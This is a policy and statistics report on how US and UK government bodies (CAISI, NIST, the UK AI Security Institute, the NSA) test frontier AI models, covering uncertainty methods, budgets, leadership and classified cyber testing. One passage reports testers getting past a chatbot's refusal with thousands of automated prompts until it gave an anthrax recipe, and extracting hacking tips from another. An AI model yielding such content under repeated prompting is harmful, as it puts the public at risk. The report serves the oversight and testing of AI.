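To find the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, only luck within each challenge matters. If the model succeeded at a rate p in ten attempts, the estimated variance of that rate is p(1 − p)/9. This is zero for the 35 challenges it always or never solved, and the other five add up to 0.104. The standard error of the average is therefore:

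√0.104 / 40 = 0.008

For generalized accuracy, the choice of challenges matters too. The standard deviation of the 40 success rates is 0.419, so the standard error is:

0.419 / √40 = 0.066

| Question | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do on these 40 challenges? | 26.5% | 25% to 28% |
| How well would it do on others like them? | 26.5% | 14% to 39% |

More attempts at the same challenges would barely narrow the wider interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 40 challenges. With 400 similar ones, the standard error would fall from 6.6 percentage points to about 2. The studies of NIST's summarization tests had similarly found that adding topics helped much more than adding reference summaries.

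The calculation for generalized accuracy also assumes that the 40 challenges resemble a random sample from the larger set, which hacking competitions don't provide.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

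Here p is the chance of a right answer. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. The method is called "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed number and the questions' difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve.

The method can produce narrower intervals because it uses answers from all the AI models to estimate how hard each question is, and the assumed curve to fill in what the sample doesn't show. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but often less uncertain. This gain depends partly on the assumption about difficulty. In the Cybench results, 35 of the 40 challenges were all or nothing, which leaves little evidence to check the curve's shape.

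The analysis can also reveal patterns that an average hides. According to NIST's *New Report*, a group of models scored about 83% on both reasoning problems involving tables and those involving logical fallacies. Each model tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but answers to the same fallacy question varied more. A tester could study the failed table questions to find a specific weakness, but would need more repeated attempts at the fallacy questions.

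Treating each question's difficulty as shared between the models also makes comparisons fairer. GPT-4o succeeded in 19% of its Cybench attempts, 7.5 percentage points below Claude. The published error bars overlap, but both models attempted the same 40 challenges. Comparing them challenge by challenge gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the difference, so Claude's lead is just large enough to be statistically significant. NIST had compared speech recognizers this way in 2000.

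### Where the statistics came from

Julia Sharp, who wrote AI 800-3 with five co-authors, is acting chief of NIST's Statistical Engineering Division. Her NIST staff page, *Julia Sharp (Fed)*, lists mixed models and uncertainty among her specialties. She joined NIST in 2023 after more than 15 years at two universities. NIST created the page that January, so she apparently arrived before the institute was set up. According to NIST, her five co-authors also wrote a CAISI report on monitoring AI systems, which suggests that they worked at CAISI.

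The collaboration is good evidence that existing staff could contribute to frontier testing. Measuring uncertainty was already part of the statistical division's mission when the National Academies' *Statistical Engineering Division* described it in 2021. But the institute already understood the basic distinction before AI 800-3. In the 2024 Claude report, the testers calculated their error bars across tasks and explained that the uncertainty mainly reflected which tasks they had chosen. AI 800-3 made that practice more precise and showed other testers how to use it.

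Mixed models were not unique to NIST either. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one with a separate adjustment for each prompt, because its data cover the same questions under several conditions. An AI safety organization with a good statistician could have done the same. NIST's advantage was that it already employed good statisticians and could publish the method as government guidance.

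### Guidance on benchmarks and uplift

CAISI's draft AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. Its three stages are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. Its treatment of uncertainty draws on a guide that NIST wrote for measurements of all kinds. It also tells testers to consider how to optimize a model's performance, so it combines NIST's measurement tradition with the newer practice of elicitation.

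Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praised the draft's structure but criticized its emphasis on average ability. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. They wanted every test to include repeated runs and changes in wording, whereas the draft treated the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

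The Princeton researchers are probably right when it comes to a company that wants to deploy an agent, because an agent that fails unpredictably is harder to manage than one with known weaknesses. But a tester looking for dangerous abilities may care less about reliability, since an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. The researchers also warned that mistakes in the answer key distort measures of a model's confidence more than measures of its accuracy, a problem that NIST's face recognition testers would have recognized.

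In November 2026, after CAISI had become CAISSI, it released a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, until 22 February 2027.

In a typical uplift study, testers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure with a harmless microbe. One group can use the AI model, and the other can use only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

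Such studies answer a more useful question than multiple-choice tests, and US AISI and UK AISI had recommended them for biology in 2024. But people vary so much that testers would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual standard of statistical significance. NIST's closest experience was its test of speech translators with Marines, where staff also had to separate the machine's contribution from what people already knew.

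### Money and leadership in 2026

CAISI had about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million. The rest was half of a $10 million loan that CAISI was to spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The bill that a House committee approved in mid-2026 would authorize $20 million. Two of the lawmakers had drafted a much broader bill with $100 million for the center, but had not introduced it.

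The center's leadership was less stable than its budget. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. As of November the head of NIST was also the center's acting director, according to ABC News.

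Burns's removal shows a risk of relying on outside recruits, since a background at an AI company can be useful but also a political liability. Someone from the old division would not have had that problem. But Fall resigned without any such connection to Anthropic, so choosing a different kind of director would not necessarily have made the job stable.

### What the publishing halt covered

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* article based on unnamed sources, says the pause was to last while the government implemented President Trump's new executive order on AI. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

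In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 (Budd, 2026). It assigns other agencies to create a classified process for testing cyber capabilities. Some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's work, according to Gizmodo. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible and to have it work alongside the National Security Agency (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

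After the halt, NIST still listed assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). The Kimi K3 assessment also gives average scores for the best US models without naming them. CAISI also released guidance, including the uplift draft and advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. In practice, the halt therefore appears to have applied to reports on individual American models. The instruction itself may have been broader, with exceptions for Chinese models, because the news reports describe it as covering model reviews in general.

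ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, given these documents. ABC also reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. Some critics feared that this arrangement would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the center attention and money.

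### What NIST provided and what it cost

Placing the institute inside NIST gave it a legal basis, so the Commerce Department could begin without waiting for a new law. NIST could also sign research agreements with outside groups. By March 2026, CAISI had arrangements with groups including METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and more than 290 organizations belonged to NIST's AI consortium. The testers could use NIST's standards staff and public comment process to turn their methods into guidance.

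NIST's reputation for neutrality may have been even more useful. A company could show NIST an unreleased model without giving it to a regulator that might punish the company for what it found. But CAISI weakens that reputation by publishing detailed results for Chinese models and withholding them for American ones, whereas NIST's old face recognition tests ranked companies from every country in the same table. CAISI's list of goals in March 2026 included tracking competition with China and supporting the use of American AI abroad. A report that a Chinese model is less secure may be correct, but readers have more reason to doubt it if the tester also aims to promote American alternatives.

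The center's lack of regulatory power made cooperation easier but also limited its influence. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. No law required the companies or other officials to act on CAISI's findings.

NIST's pay was another constraint. In an undated advertisement, NIST offered $100,000 for a one-year associate, who would not be a federal employee, to do statistics for the GenAI program. Christiano's appointment shows that a few leading specialists would work for the government anyway, but a testing program can't count on hiring many of them.

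Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another part of the Commerce Department, or to the Department of Energy, War or State. The House bill calls for a study of moving it within Commerce. Energy has more experience with classified weapons work and more computing power. But moving the center would not protect it from White House instructions to stop publishing, because those departments also answer to the president. It would also put the testers further from NIST's statisticians, unless the two agencies arranged to keep working together.

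## Testing capacity built elsewhere: the UK institute and US security agencies

Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the same November 2023 summit where Raimondo announced the American one. The British government put its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than building it on a measurement laboratory, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. If the UK institute can test frontier models as well as its American counterpart, NIST's decades of testing AI were not essential to the work, though they may have helped.

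### Starting without a measurement laboratory

The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023, so it had a few months' head start. Seven months after the summit, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

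The AI Security Institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, seems to have contributed little or nothing to the UK institute. The institute doesn't mention the laboratory when describing its own resources or its leaders' careers. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* refers to a partnership with a different government laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The National Physical Laboratory might have given informal advice that isn't on the public record, but Britain set up the institute without housing it there.

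Pay was a problem in Britain too. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many gave up far more at AI companies. So a government can hire some of these specialists without matching their salaries. But most of them would count as outside recruits. Their record shows that such recruits can test frontier models without a measurement laboratory, but not whether a laboratory could have done this testing without hiring from outside.

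### Vulnerabilities and budgets

In spring 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they used an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of work.

The institute was also the only government organization outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

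Transformer reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is an imperfect measure of skill because companies choose what to publish, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately or spent more of its time on capabilities than on safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

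Money could also explain the difference. The UK institute receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million, but comparisons with CAISI's budget vary because they count different things:

| Comparison | UK money | US money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's "almost six times" | $88 million a year | $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
| The claim that CAISI gets "one-eighth" as much | $88 million a year | $10 million from Congress alone | 8.8 |
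| The totals in The Star | $480 million | $10 million for one year | 48 |

The last ratio is misleading, because the $480 million (£360 million) presumably covers several years. The UK institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

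Budget matters because elicitation is expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK institute's July 2026 warning that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A tester with little money may conclude that a model can't do something when it would have succeeded in a longer run. With nearly six times the funding, the UK institute could have found more vulnerabilities than CAISI even if their staff were equally good.

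### Inspect and HiBayES

The UK institute also built its own measurement tools, including Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" (the prompts, tools and agent software the AI model works with) and a "scorer" that marks the results. NIST had published scoring software for its speech tests, but the entrants supplied everything corresponding to a solver. With Inspect, a tester can improve the solver and rerun the same tasks, which makes elicitation much easier to organize.

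The institute developed HiBayES, a statistical method that uses the same family of statistical models as AI 800-3 and came out at least seven months earlier. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (*HiBayES*, 2025) designed it to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for an AI model's ability and uses the test results to work out how probable each value is.

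HiBayES also uses partial pooling. A test with five cryptography tasks gives little information about a model's skill at cryptography, but the model's results on other hacking tasks provide some more. A simplified version of the calculation is:

estimate = (n × success rate on this kind of task + k × average success rate on all kinds) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of tasks of this kind, and k is larger when results tend to be similar across different kinds of task. Suppose a model fails all five cryptography tasks but succeeds at 40% of hacking tasks overall, and k is 5. The estimate for cryptography is (0 + 2)/10, or 20%. If the model had failed 50 out of 50 cryptography tasks, the estimate would be about 4%, because it would rely much less on the other results.

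Frontier testers should be careful with this method because it also pulls high scores down. A model that solved all five cryptography tasks would get an estimate of 70%, so the method could understate an unusually strong ability in one dangerous area. Adding tasks in that area would reduce the problem.

Luettgau and colleagues also discuss safety thresholds. If a test score of 25% is the threshold for concern, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a model's true success rate is above 25%. If a model solves 6 of 20 tasks, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that probability is about 74%. Officials still have to decide whether that is high enough to act on.

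Five researchers at the UK institute wrote the HiBayES paper, drawing on statistical practice in the natural and social sciences. So Britain gained good statistical methods for evaluation within two years by hiring researchers, whereas NIST already had statisticians on staff.

The UK institute can't regulate companies, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained.

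### Weapons knowledge in other US agencies

NIST could not have supplied its own experts on nuclear weapons, but the Energy Department has them at the laboratories that design and maintain the American arsenal. Anthropic has said that specialists from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Anthropic and the agency later developed a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency provided a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from subjects such as nuclear medicine, and Anthropic used it to write test questions and build the filter. The government's experts didn't need to be good at AI engineering, because Anthropic did the engineering.

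The TRAINS task force, formed in November 2024, was meant to make this kind of help routine, with agencies contributing expertise and facilities to joint tests. Few of its results seem to be public, so it is hard to judge how much each agency did. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also directed the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this work could include joint testing.

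### Executive Order 14409

By May 2026 spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), mostly favored the security agencies. It makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". NIST's director is only one of the officials who must be consulted, though Transformer reports that CAISI is expected to play a "crucial" role.

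Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It came with no new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed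 what remained unknown.

The tests measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), so they don't cover biological or chemical weapons. The White House told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The official in that headline, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba, did not disclose whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

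Leaving out open-weight models is a serious gap. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A dangerous ability the NSA finds in a closed model may therefore be available to everyone within a year. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models separately.

### What critics object to

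Many of the objections concern secrecy. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label, which depends on "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a commentator who said that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The engineers who would have to fix a weakness might therefore not be allowed to know how the government found it.

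The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments. One candidate is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which worked with NIST on TrojAI. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

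The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The think tank is a harsh critic of President Trump, but a company that had watched this happen would understandably hesitate to refuse a test. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over the framework.

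Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a threshold, whether public or classified, should only be a first screen, followed by wider tests of dangerous capabilities and a way to detect later changes to a model. Further training can give a model new abilities after the government has categorized it.

### Borrowed expertise and its limits

If the old division had received the job in late 2023 and these agencies had cooperated, Energy Department scientists could have judged answers about nuclear weapons, and NSA specialists could have judged whether an attack would work on a real network. NIST would then have lacked only elicitation skills, engineering skills and speed. Its staff would have had to learn to build agents and simulated networks, and to use them within weeks of getting a new model. Anthropic did much of the engineering in the nuclear work,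 but a company has less reason to help when the aim is to find out how dangerous its unreleased model is.

Secrecy would have made the remaining skills harder to learn. NIST's older tests improved partly because outsiders could examine the data and criticize the scores. In a classified test, only cleared people can notice a poor prompt or a wrong answer key. NIST could have limited the problem by developing its methods on harmless stand-ins and asking cleared experts to check how well the stand-ins matched the real danger. It would still have needed some cleared staff and classified computers.

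The security agencies also have missions that conflict with neutral testing. According to Defense One, the NSA has used Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to assess how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking ability has reasons to keep quiet about it, and its best specialists may be busy when a new model arrives. NIST doesn't use the models this way, which is a good reason to have a separate tester even if the NSA knows far more about hacking.

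Expertise also doesn't guarantee access. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Parts of the NSA later lost access to Mythos 5 temporarily because of the export control dispute. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the testing institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The old division would therefore have had to negotiate its own agreements with the companies, even with the security agencies' support.
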